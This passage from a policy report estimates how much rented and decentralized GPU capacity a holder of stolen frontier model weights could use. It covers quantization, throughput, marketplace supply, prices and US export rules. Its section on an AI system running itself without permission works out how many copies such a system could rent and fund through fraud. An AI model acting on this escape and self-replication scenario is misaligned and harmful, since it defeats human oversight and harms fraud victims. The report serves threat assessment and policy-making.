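| Half a B200 server, 4-bit format native to the chip | 4 | 111 | 444 |
| Half a B200 server, 4-bit format native to the chip | 64 | 32 | 2,060 |

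Total output rises with the number of requests because the GPUs can read a weight once and use it for several requests. The saving is smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, where different requests use different experts. If the router chose experts at random, 64 requests would together need about three-quarters of them at each step, or about 370 GB. An H200 server could read that in about 10 milliseconds, which would allow each request 100 tokens per second. The measured step took 60 milliseconds because the server also had to process new prompts, read the stored conversations and pass data between GPUs.

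Under heavy load, a real server should therefore deliver roughly a sixth of the bandwidth ceiling. Bandwidth is still a good way to compare chips. The B200 has 1.67 times the H200's bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis measured 1.70 times the throughput at the same speed per user and in the same number format.

Newer hardware changes these figures substantially. The figures in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* imply that a B300 server can produce about 3,100 output tokens per second, enough to serve about 60 requests at once at 50 tokens per second each. Kimi K3 is more demanding because it reads 52 GB of active weights per token. A 10-trillion-parameter model with the same share of active weights would read about 185 GB per token, and communication between its servers would slow it further.

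### What 4-bit weights cost in quality

All of this assumes 4 bits per weight. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. Small groups of weights share a scale that sets how far apart the levels are.

How much quality a model loses when its weights are rounded depends first on how the developer trained it. Moonshot AI rounded Kimi K3's weights to 4 bits during the later stages of training, so training compensated for the rounding. Kimi K2.6 also comes with 4-bit weights by default. Someone who stole a model like these would have a compact copy with no further loss of quality. If a developer keeps its weights at 16 bits, the thief has to round them after training, which is the case most published tests examine.

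Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits causes only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, on mathematics, science and programming. The models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Rounding their weights to 4 bits could leave accuracy intact, but using fewer bits carried a significant risk of reducing it. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model usually lost less than 4 points on reasoning tests at 4 bits. The losses were concentrated in hard problems with long solutions, where small errors can build up over many steps.

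Long tasks matter most here, because a thief would probably want to run the model as an agent that works through many steps with software tools. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) warns that the academic benchmarks behind the reassuring results may not reflect realistic use. Results on agent tasks support that warning. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues, who tested compressed models on twelve such tasks. At 4 bits, the models lost only 1 to 3 percent on tool use and workflow planning, but 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications.

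Average scores can also hide changes in behaviour. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined coding agents that run their programs and learn from the errors. At 4-bit precision, the agents' final scores could hold steady even though they solved problems differently and failed in different ways.

Going below 4 bits would save more memory. At 2 bits, the 3-trillion-parameter model's weights would take 750 GB by the formula and fit on one H200 server. But quality falls faster, especially in small models. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), one 3-bit method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test from 17.5 to 4.5 percent and doubled the length of its reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model lost 4 percent on average under the same method. Longer reasoning also uses more GPU time, which offsets some of the benefit of using less memory.

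*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) compared a 4-bit and a 2-bit version of a 30-billion-parameter model on 40 mathematics problems. The 4-bit version solved 65 percent and the 2-bit version 50 percent, but the sample is small. Lookup tables also raised the "2-bit" version's actual size to more than 7 bits per weight, so it would not help someone short of memory.

Larger models tolerate rounding better in several of these studies, which suggests that a model with trillions of parameters would lose less. But the trend may not continue from 70 billion parameters to 3 trillion. Four bits is a reasonable planning assumption. If it proved too coarse for a particular model, 8 bits would double the memory, and a 3-trillion-parameter model would need two B300 servers or three H200 servers by the formula alone.

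A 10 percent drop in performance on realistic tasks could also erase a stolen model's lead over the best open-weight models, which already run at 4 bits.

### Consumer cards and the internet

Much of the hardware on marketplaces and decentralized networks is gaming cards with 24 or 32 GB of memory. By the formula, the 1-trillion-parameter model could fit on 21 of the smaller cards or 16 of the larger ones, or 25 and 19 with the 20 percent allowance. In practice it would take more, because the simplest way to divide a model is to give each card whole layers. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers of about 10 GB each, so a 24 GB card holds two and the model needs 31 cards. A 32 GB card could just hold three, with almost no memory left for conversations.

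The GPUs need fast connections to each other as well as enough memory. Inside an H200 server, each GPU can send 450 GB per second to the others. A home or small office with a 500-megabit connection, the minimum that Akash's audit accepts, can send about 0.06 GB per second, roughly 7,000 times less.

Engineers can split a model across GPUs in two main ways. They can divide every layer among all the GPUs, which then have to combine their results at every layer. This works inside a server but is far too slow over the internet. They can also build a pipeline, in which each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its result to the next machine. With Kimi K2.6, each machine sends only 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14 kilobytes, which a 500-megabit link can send in a quarter of a millisecond.

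The delay between machines is the larger problem for a pipeline. If a message takes 30 milliseconds to travel between homes, a token that passes through 31 cards spends almost a second in transit. The model can't start the next token until the last one is finished, so each conversation produces about one token per second. Several conversations can share the pipeline, which raises the total output but doesn't speed up any of them. Bandwidth becomes a problem again with long prompts. A 142,000-token prompt requires sending 2 GB of data at each hop, which takes more than half a minute over a 500-megabit link.

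Petals, released in 2022, was the best-known early system of this kind. Its developers, Borzunov and colleagues, reported that it could run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer GPUs connected over the internet at about one token per second. A frontier model in the smallest scenario has almost six times as many parameters.

Newer systems use the connections better. *Parallax* (2025) describes a scheduler that decides which layers each machine holds, then chooses a route through the machines for each request. It reports shorter delays and higher throughput on real volunteer machines than earlier decentralized systems achieved, and concludes that volunteer hardware could be a practical and affordable way to run models. However, the comparison is with other decentralized systems, so the system could still be far slower than a single server.

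*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents BloomBee, a system that tries to reduce both the number of hops and the data sent at each one. Operators often speed up a large model by having a small one predict several tokens ahead for the large model to check. BloomBee's developers found that over the internet, unlike in a data centre, sending all those predictions took so long that the technique made the system slower.

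vLLM (2026) reports that in a collection of real coding sessions, the median session had 43 turns and the median turn produced 444 tokens, or roughly 19,000 tokens per session. A model running at 50 tokens per second writes that much in about six minutes. At one token per second it needs more than five hours, and every machine in the chain has to stay online the whole time.

Scattered consumer cards therefore shouldn't count towards the capacity for running a frontier model. They could produce answers slowly, and an AI system with nowhere else to run might accept the speed, but they are too slow for the kind of activity that makes a stolen model dangerous. Consumer cards in one place are a borderline case. Three machines with eight 32 GB cards each have 768 GB in total. That is too little for the middle model, but on a fast local network they could run the smallest one, though more slowly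 than a proper server would.

### How many agents one server keeps busy

On each turn, an AI agent sends the model its history, gets back a short instruction, runs a program or opens a file, and adds the result to the history. In the sessions that vLLM describes, the median request contained 142,000 tokens of input, but the model had already processed more than 96 percent of them in earlier turns. If the server has enough memory to keep the results of that processing, it has to process fewer than 6,000 new tokens per turn.

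Two organisations have measured how many agents a given set of GPUs can serve at once. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the responses become too slow. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, requests average 27,000 input tokens and simulated tools take about a second to respond. SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, which vLLM used, has much longer requests. The table converts their published results to eight GPUs for comparison. The GB300 results come from racks that link up to 72 GPUs, so they reflect the chips' performance in a large installation.

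| Model | Hardware | Test | Speed per agent (tokens per second) | Agents per eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | H200 | Artificial Analysis | 30 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | GB300 rack | Artificial Analysis | 30 | 460 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | 12 GB300s | AgentX | 58 | 171 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 16 GB300s | AgentX | 63 | 24 |

NVIDIA published the two results at 30 tokens per second and had an interest in making its new racks look good beside its old servers. It tuned the GB300 configuration itself. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the testers built the H200 configuration in-house and thought it might have more room for improvement. The true gap is probably smaller than 40 to 1, but it is still very large.

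In the smallest scenario, one H200 server could run an estimated 10 to 30 agents. The upper figure comes from the Kimi K2.6 measurements, in which 32 simultaneous requests each got 29 tokens per second. Those requests contained about as much new text as a typical agent's turn, but the server had no long histories to store for them. The lower figure comes from the H200 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran 11 agents on a larger model with a heavier load.

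For the middle scenario, one B300 server with eight GPUs could serve about 12 agents at once. In vLLM's test of Kimi K3, each agent accounted for nearly 4,000 tokens per second of total traffic, almost all of it stored history that the server could reuse. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per GPU on the same kind of work, at 50 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* puts the B200 figure at 3,976, enough for about 16 agents on the two servers that the model needs.

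Nobody has published measurements for a 10-trillion-parameter model. If the number of agents fell in proportion to the increase in active weights, the five B200 servers that hold one copy would serve about 11 agents, or two per server. This estimate is crude, and delays between the servers could make the actual number lower.

All the estimates of agents per server are likely to rise as software improves. vLLM found that one change to the order in which a server handles requests increased DeepSeek V4 Pro's throughput on B300s by up to 93 percent, and Artificial Analysis saw configurations for that model improve almost daily after its release. Better software does much less to reduce the memory the weights take up, so the number of servers per copy is a more dependable figure for rule-makers than the number of agents per server, which may be out of date within months.

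Twelve agents running nonstop for a week work about 2,000 hours, as many as 50 people working 40 hours each. This compares only hours worked, since an agent may be much faster than a person at one task and fail completely at another. In the middle scenario, a criminal group with a stolen model could get that many hours from a single B300 server. A state programme running 1,000 agents at once would need more than 80 B300 servers, or about 440 B200 servers if the model had 10 trillion parameters.

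## Counting the capacity that could really be used

Marketplaces and decentralized networks advertise hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Someone with a stolen model needs between one and ten whole servers, all free at the same time. The advertised totals don't reliably show how many such servers are available, because they include gaming cards, machines that other customers are already using and sometimes hardware that doesn't exist.

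A useful count starts with every GPU that the companies advertise and narrows it in steps to those that are real, online and built for data centres. The next step is to keep only GPUs grouped in a server with enough memory for a model. The last steps are to count how many of those servers are free now, and how many a renter could keep for weeks. Public evidence is reasonable for the early steps but limited for the later ones.

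### What the companies advertise

The largest claim comes from Aethir, a decentralized network that supplies computing power for AI, gaming and blockchain projects. Aethir's *Decentralized GPU Compute* (2026), a February post, advertises a network of "nearly 440K GPUs". Later, the post gives the figure as around 440,000 "GPU containers", including "thousands" of H100s, H200s, B200s and other chips suited to AI. Aethir's *FAQ* mixes the two units in one sentence, describing a "GPU container capacity" of over 435,000 GPUs that grew nearly tenfold in six months.

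Aethir's container total may exceed its number of GPUs. Aethir's *The Container* defines a container as a "virtual endpoint" where a customer's application runs, and Aethir's *What is the Checker Node* lists rendering a game, running an AI inference task and powering a virtual phone as examples of its work. One GPU can do several small jobs of this kind at once. Aethir's dashboard describes a gaming customer that ran five games at once on a single RTX 4070, a consumer card. If each game had its own container, which Aethir does not specify, that card would add five to the total.

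The number of chips that could run a frontier model is much smaller. *Aethir GPU Infrastructure*, a sales page from an authorised partner, lists 435,000 containers and more than 5,000 B200s, H200s and H100s, a chip count equal to about 1 percent of the container count. Aethir's revenue fits the smaller number better. The company reports $147 million a year, which is less than 4 cents an hour per GPU if it has 440,000 GPUs. With 5,000 GPUs, it would be $3.36 an hour per GPU, close to the market price of a data-centre chip. Some of the money presumably comes from gaming, so this is only a rough check.

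The marketplace GPU.net makes the next largest claim. Its homepage advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, according to *GPU.net* by Nanos, Nishball and Patel. The average of almost 2,900 GPUs per provider suggests that the providers are commercial cloud companies rather than people with a few spare cards.

Akash's numbers are far smaller and easier to check, because the network publishes statistics. Kembery put its supply at 85 A100s in 2024, when a mid-tier AI company might own 5,400. An undated capacity page from Akash Network shows 645 GPUs of all types at 73 providers. Akash Network also claims more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed across the network" in a list of milestones that mentions a revenue record from February 2025. But *Akash Network AKT* (2026), an investment analysis using the network's own data feed, gives 249 GPUs at 61 providers on 23 June 2026, 119 of them in use. The claim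 of 1,000 may include every GPU that ever joined, in which case about three-quarters had left by then.

Demand on Akash has also been small. TokenPost, citing the research firm Messari, reports that average use fell 57.4 percent in a quarter, to 84 GPUs. The investment analysis cites a projection that customers would spend about $7,500 a day across the whole network in June 2026. At Akash's November price, that would rent about 114 H100s around the clock, or 14 servers.

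For other networks, it is harder to tell how much of the reported total could be used. Chutes' *Node Growth Analytics* gives an unusually specific live count of 837 GPUs, including 600 H200s and 24 B200s. Chutes sells "serverless" computing, in which the platform manages the machines, so its customers have less control than someone who rents a server. Coinlive reports a claim that the Gonka network has more than 9,000 high-memory GPUs such as H100s and H200s. Gonka's hosts appear to run inference jobs for the network, and hardware used that way is no help to someone who needs to load their own weights.

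*Aethir's 94-Country GPU Cloud* (Noda, 2026) gives 2,752 verified GPUs for io.net and compares this with Aethir's 440,000 containers as if the units were the same. Adding up all of these claims just as uncritically gives about 574,000 GPUs. The sum excludes Vast.ai, Hydra Host and most small providers because they don't appear to publish comparable totals.

### Fake, idle and double-counted hardware

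Decentralized networks often pay hosts in tokens for joining or for staying ready, whether or not anyone rents from them. Aethir, for example, pays hosts for keeping containers on standby and pays extra for the time customers use them. These payments help a new network build supply before it has customers, but they also reward people for claiming capacity they don't have.

This happened to io.net in 2024, when people expected the network to give free tokens to early participants. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, the network had recently reported over half a million nodes. Its own tests reduced the figure to 120,000 "verified" nodes, but attackers had gamed that number too. The company settled on about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and able to work in a cluster. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was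 attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that around 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect.

Only a tenth of the GPUs that io.net first called verified passed its final check. Some of the rest may have been real machines that were switched off or unsuitable for clusters, so a tenth is the minimum share that existed. The episode is more than two years old and io.net has since tightened its checks, but it is still the best public evidence of how much a network's dashboard can differ from its actual hardware when tokens are at stake.

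Even when the GPUs are real, a high utilisation rate on a rental network may reflect mining rather than use by customers. Pearl is a blockchain that pays GPU owners for multiplying matrices, and its backers market this work as AI inference. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimated that the network occupied the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs in mid-2026 and produced no useful AI computation. The main mining program showed no sign of code for running AI models and appeared to generate its matrices at random.

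Basu's data also roughly show what hardware token rewards attract. Of 8,012 machines in one mining pool, 289 (3.6 percent) worked at the speed of an H100 or better. The rest were mostly gaming cards. The classification uses speed alone, so it groups the A100, a data-centre chip, with a popular gaming card.

Capacity totals can also be too high because GPUs that exist and work are counted twice. Nanos and colleagues rented two machines through GPU.net. One was in a Montreal data centre belonging to Hyperstack, a brand of NexGen Cloud, and the other was in a Melbourne data centre belonging to Sharon AI. Both are cloud companies that could offer the same machines themselves or through other marketplaces. Adding GPU.net's 121,000 GPUs to its suppliers' own totals will therefore count many of them twice.

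It also makes the decentralized market look larger than it is. Aethir spreads its 440,000 containers over some 200 locations, an average of 2,200 at each, which is too many for a private home. Much of the supply these companies call decentralized is probably ordinary data centres selling through a new channel. A thief could still use that hardware, but it belongs to established companies with addresses and staff.

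### What testers and live listings found

SemiAnalysis' reviewers tried to rent from several of these companies for ClusterMAX 2.0, which followed about six months after the first round in March 2025 (SemiAnalysis, 2025). At GPU.net, every SXM H100 and H200, the version used in fast eight-GPU servers, seemed to be unavailable and returned a "Booking Error". The reviewers eventually got one machine with a single H100 of the slower PCIe type and another with two L40S cards, but neither machine could hold a frontier model.

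Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Akash Network* that they could not get an H100 or H200 on Akash, and that their request for an RTX 4090 gaming card drew no bids in several hours.

Only Hydra Host, a marketplace that draws on many data centres, had suitable whole servers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *Hydra Host* that eight types of GPU were "at capacity", including the A100 and B200. But the platform offered an eight-GPU H100 server in one location and eight-GPU H200 servers in three. Customers had to pay for a week in advance and were promised a refund for unused time. Any one of the H200 servers could have held the 1-trillion-parameter model.

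The market then tightened. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that short-term capacity had sold out for every type of GPU by the spring. Half of the providers that the firm asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and some large providers had stopped selling single servers. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps buyers find GPUs and sells market data, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject but also an unusually good view of it.

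Even in a shortage, marketplaces listed some machines for renters willing to pay enough. On 31 May 2026, Basu found ten offers of H100 SXMs on Vast.ai, with a lowest price of $1.47 an hour and a median of $4.18, and 20 offers of A100s. An offer can cover anything from one GPU to a whole server, so the ten H100 offers could include between zero and ten whole servers. CCIR's *Vast.ai Observatory* (2026), a tracker that checks the marketplace every three hours, recorded 1,762 offers across 12 types of chip in early May. It also sorts offers by number of GPUs, so a researcher with access to its data could count the whole servers listed.

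Vast.ai's *August 2026 Product Update* (2026) gives two later signs of more supply for large models. It announces more B200s, without giving a number, and ready-made templates for running a model as large as Kimi K3. Honest customers evidently want to run models of this size on the marketplace. The templates include versions at 1 and 2 bits per weight, perhaps because many customers can't find a machine with enough memory for the 4-bit version.

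The share of machines standing idle can change within weeks, so estimates of free capacity can quickly go out of date. According to Basu, about 43 percent of the cheaper GPUs on Vast.ai were idle before Pearl's mining program came out in May 2026, and about 6 percent were idle two weeks later. Prices for these GPUs rose by 38 percent, while prices for data-centre GPUs rose by only about 15 percent, which Basu attributes to general demand for AI.

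Long rentals are scarcer than short ones. According to SemiAnalysis, short-term rental mostly offers what is left over after longer contracts, and large providers prefer to sell at least a year at a time. They negotiate these deals privately with each customer. Neither option quite suits a renter who wants a server for several weeks, because a casual marketplace rental may end early and a contract involves a sales team.

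### What one copy costs per hour

Prices vary by provider and by how the source measures them. *Vast.ai GPU rental pricing* (2026) gives June median prices of $1.93 an hour for an H100 SXM, $4.00 for an H200 and $4.23 for a B200. Its H100 price is less than half of Basu's from a few days or weeks earlier, which may be because customers had already taken the cheap machines and Basu saw mainly the expensive ones that were left. On 25 November, Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* put the average H100 price at $2.73 and listed no price for the H200, B200 or B300.

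The table multiplies these prices by the number of GPUs one copy needs at 4 bits per weight. CCIR's range covers three tiers of provider outside Vast.ai on 3 May 2026.

| Model size | Hardware for one copy | Hourly cost at Vast.ai's June medians | Hourly cost in CCIR's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 H200 server | $32 | $27–57 |
| 3 trillion | 2 B200 servers | $68 | $77–138 |
| 10 trillion | 5 B200 servers | $169 | $193–344 |

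Over a 30-day month, the Vast.ai prices come to about $23,000, $49,000 and $122,000. A single H100 server at Akash's price would cost only $22 an hour, but it would barely hold the smallest model. Storage and data transfer cost extra, though a model's output is only text and takes up little space. Prices can go much higher in a shortage. SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay $14 an hour for each B200 on Amazon's cloud. At that price, the two servers for the middle model would cost $224 an hour.

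### From advertised GPUs to running copies

Some evidence supports each early cut. Between 10 and 100 percent of the advertised GPUs may be real, and the low figure is based on io.net's experience. Of those, between 25 and 99 percent may be online. The low figure comes from comparing Akash's current count with its earlier claim, and the high one is the uptime that Aethir's reseller advertises. Data-centre chips with enough memory make up about 1 percent of Aethir's containers and 3.6 percent of the machines in Basu's mining pool.

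Estimating the number of data-centre GPUs directly is safer than multiplying the low figures together, which applies the same doubt several times. Aethir's 1 percent, for example, is a share of all its containers, including any that don't correspond to a separate GPU. The product would be about 160 data-centre GPUs across all the networks, but Chutes alone counts 600 H200s.

The low case is 3,000 GPUs, with 2,500 from Aethir (half of what its reseller claims) and 500 from everyone else. It includes none from GPU.net, on the assumption that all of GPU.net's machines belong to companies outside this market. The high case is 20,000. It includes the full 5,000 that Aethir's reseller claims, all 2,752 of io.net's GPUs, nearly all of Chutes', and about 6,000 from GPU.net, on the assumption that 5 percent of its 121,000 are suitable. The remaining 5,500 or so are a guess at what Vast.ai, Hydra Host,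 Akash and small providers could add. Both cases leave out Gonka, whose 9,000 GPUs would raise the high case by 45 percent.

| Step | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised | 574,000 GPUs | 574,000 GPUs | Mostly companies' own claims |
| Real, online and data-centre grade | 3,000 GPUs | 20,000 GPUs | Part claimed, part assumed |
| Grouped in eight-GPU servers | 187 servers | 2,250 servers | Assumed: 50% and 90% of the GPUs |
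| Free now | 9 servers | 338 servers | 5% and 15%, from measured or projected use of other GPUs |
| Free for weeks | 5 servers | 270 servers | Assumed: 50% and 80% |
| Copies of a 1-trillion model | 5 | 270 | One H200 server each |
| Copies of a 3-trillion model | 0 | 67 | Two linked H200 servers each; share of linked servers assumed |
| Copies of a 10-trillion model | 0 | 9 | Six linked H200 servers each; share of linked servers assumed |

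Nobody has published an idle rate for eight-GPU servers across these companies, so the figures for free servers are based on other hardware. The 5 percent is close to the idle share of cheap GPUs on Vast.ai after the mining rush. The 15 percent comes from a proposal to Akash's token holders, which projected that customers would use about 85 percent of a group of GPUs the network manages.

The two larger models need linked servers. In the high case, half of the free servers are linked to one other server and a fifth belong to a linked group of six. In the low case, a fifth are linked to one other, but a fifth of five servers is only one, so there are no pairs. These shares are also assumptions. SemiAnalysis had difficulty finding eight free servers together, which suggests that large groups are rare.

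Newer hardware would change the middle row most. If every free server were a B300, the high case would allow 270 copies instead of 67. Aethir's reseller advertises B300s, but no independent count shows how many a customer could get. If every free server were an H100, the high case would drop to 45 copies of the middle model and five of the largest.

The low case is probably too low, since Hydra Host alone had at least four suitable servers on the day of the test. The high case is right only if every guess is off in the same direction, and even then it amounts to 2,160 GPUs, less than half a percent of the advertised total. On a typical day in 2026, a renter could probably have found hardware for tens of copies of the smallest model, a handful of the middle one, and at most one of the largest.

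This count covers only machines idle at the current price. A renter who waits for others to come free, or pays more to take servers when their current rentals end, could collect more than the table shows, up to some fraction of the 187 to 2,250 servers in existence.

### What each kind of user would need

On these numbers, a criminal group would have a good chance of finding a server for one copy of a 1-trillion-parameter model in any given week. It doesn't need the server for a month, because it can run a fraud campaign for a few days, save the results and start again elsewhere. The relevant supply is therefore closer to the 9 to 338 servers that are free now. The cost, about $32 an hour, would not deter a group that already makes money from fraud. For a 3-trillion-parameter model, the group would need a B300 server or two linked older ones, so it would have to search longer and choose from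 fewer companies.

A state programme that wanted to run 1,000 agents at once on the middle model would need about 125 B200 servers in linked pairs, at 16 agents per pair. In the high case there are 135 linked servers in total, so the programme would have to rent nearly all of them at the same time, from many different owners. In the low case it couldn't run even one copy. The largest model would need about 440 servers, far more than are available even in the high case.

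Ordinary cloud contracts offer far more. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, or 1,875 servers' worth. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, ByteDance arranged to use 36,000 GPUs through a single company in Malaysia. That cluster has nearly 17 times as many GPUs as the high case. These commercial deals involved no stolen models, but they indicate where a large user would look for capacity.

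National totals are larger still. IAPS takes its figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents for China's use of rented chips from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* King compiled it from press reports and treats it as a lower limit. The upper limit, 9 million, is an estimate of all the computing power that can be rented commercially, including from the largest clouds. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that serving all of China's AI inference takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.

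If each GPU counts as one H100-equivalent, the 20,000 data-centre GPUs in the high case come to about 0.2 percent of King's 9 million. Newer chips count for more than one, but the share would stay small. Bollinger and colleagues claim that frontier-level reasoning depends on a few cloud providers. The capacity figures support this claim for an operation with thousands of agents, but not for one with a dozen, which needs only a single server that several small companies can supply.

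An AI system running itself without permission would start with needs like the criminal group's and might end up with needs like the state's. One copy of the middle model on two B200 servers could work about as many hours as 67 people. The 67 copies in the high case would match about 4,500 people, and the 270 copies of the smallest model would match between 11,000 and 34,000. So the scattered market could, at best, support the lower end of METR's range of thousands to millions of workers. Matching a million workers would take almost 240,000 B200s running the middle model.

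Such a system might run out of usable hardware on these networks before it runs out of money, if METR is right about how much it could earn from email fraud. At Vast.ai's median price, $100 million would pay for about 168 copies of the middle model for a year, two and a half times as many as the hardware could run even in the high case. To keep growing, the system would have to break into other machines or rent from the larger cloud companies.

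Rapid growth would also be visible in market data. When miners rushed into Vast.ai in May 2026, the jump in prices and utilisation was visible within two weeks. A population of AI agents renting every free data-centre server would have a similar effect, though a single copy would not move prices. An observer who looked only at prices couldn't tell such a population apart from a new mining craze or a popular open-weight model.

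## Testing current law against a small rental

Suppose someone with a stolen model rents one to five eight-GPU servers, each from a different host, through a marketplace like Vast.ai or a network like Akash. If the model has 1 trillion parameters, each server can hold its own copy. A larger model may have to span several servers, which works only if the servers are in the same building or on the same fast network. At Vast.ai's June prices, the renter would pay about $32 to $169 an hour.

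A law could cover this rental through the machine, the host, the marketplace or the renter. Export controls apply mostly to the machine, sanctions apply to the renter, and cybersecurity laws apply mainly to larger companies. These laws matter for screening if they require someone to identify the renter.

### Why renting out a chip is not exporting it

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over a network fell outside US export controls, and reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that foreigners' remote use of software on US servers was not an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

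On this view, neither the hosts nor the marketplace exports anything when the rental starts. The renter might, because under BIS's cloud opinions, the customer is the exporter of any data they send abroad through the service. Someone in the United States who uploads stolen weights to a foreign server is probably exporting them.

BIS has kept its 2009 position. Its new rule still regulates shipments and transfers of chips, but how it treats some of them depends on who will use the chips remotely.

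### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as section 744.24 of the US export regulations. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, ship them between foreign countries, or transfer them within a foreign country when three conditions hold. The chips must be going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power. The customer must be a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The person sending or transferring the chips must know both of these facts.

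The embargoed countries, which US regulations call Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the volume is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. The rule covers the main data-centre chips and the servers that contain them, even when a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into its own product.

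"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer when someone ignores known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls growing emphasis on this full definition the most important trend in BIS enforcement. A data centre manager who suspects that a large customer belongs to a Chinese company can't safely avoid asking. A Vast.ai host's position is less clear. The platform decides who may rent, so it would be hard to accuse the host of deliberately avoiding the question.

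The rule also applies when a chip's use changes after export. If a foreign data centre starts providing enough computing power to the listed companies, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale, so buying a server second-hand doesn't remove the duty. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

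In the rule, BIS also says data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through another company. This is the closest that current US export law comes to a screening duty for ordinary rentals. But the duty is part of complying with the licence requirement, so a host that could never reach the threshold has little reason to think it applies. The check is also about nationality and ownership, so a company headquartered in France would pass even if its owners were criminals.

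Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. A data centre above the threshold may therefore have to find out what customers are running as well as who they are.

Hosts inside the United States seem to fall outside the rule. BIS says it applies to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement attaches to exports and to movements of chips abroad. A US host who buys a server from a US dealer and keeps it at home does neither. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

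### How far one server is from the threshold

TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 GPUs

An eight-GPU H100 server has a TPP of about 126,000, or about 1 percent of the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using rounded TPP values based on their published speeds. The last column uses the number of servers that one copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model needs at 4 bits per weight.

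| Chip | Approximate TPP per GPU | GPUs needed to reach the threshold | One eight-GPU server | One copy of a 10-trillion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 1.1% of threshold | 10.5% (10 servers) |
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 1.1% | 6.3% (6 servers) |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2.4% | 12% (5 servers) |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 4% | 12% (3 servers) |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory, so it can hold a larger model without getting any closer to the threshold.

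No rental in the test case comes near the threshold. Even a Chinese company could rent 94 H200 servers in one data centre and stay below it. Those servers could hold 94 copies of a 1-trillion-parameter model, enough to run roughly 940 to 2,800 AI agents at the rates estimated earlier. With B200s, the limit would be 41 servers, which could hold 20 copies of a 3-trillion-parameter model and run about 320 agents. BIS says the rule covers computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold suits training much better.

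The threshold is also high compared with the whole decentralized market. In the low case of the capacity count, nine suitable servers were free across all the companies. If they were H200 servers, together they would reach less than a tenth of the threshold. Only the high case, with 338 free servers, would exceed it, at about 3.6 times the threshold.

A small rental might still require a licence at a large data centre, depending on how the threshold is counted. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as computing power provided to "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley refers to power provided to "an entity". If the total covers all such customers together, a data centre already close to the limit could need a licence before accepting one more small Chinese renter. The rule would then cover the test case, but only because of the host's other customers. A host with a single server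 would be unaffected under either reading.

### Home hosts and linked data centres

A server in a spare room or small office probably does not count as a data centre, which normally means a facility built or fitted out for computing. The classification matters little while the threshold is about 95 H100 servers, because a host with one machine would be 99 percent below the limit even if BIS declared every room with a server to be a data centre.

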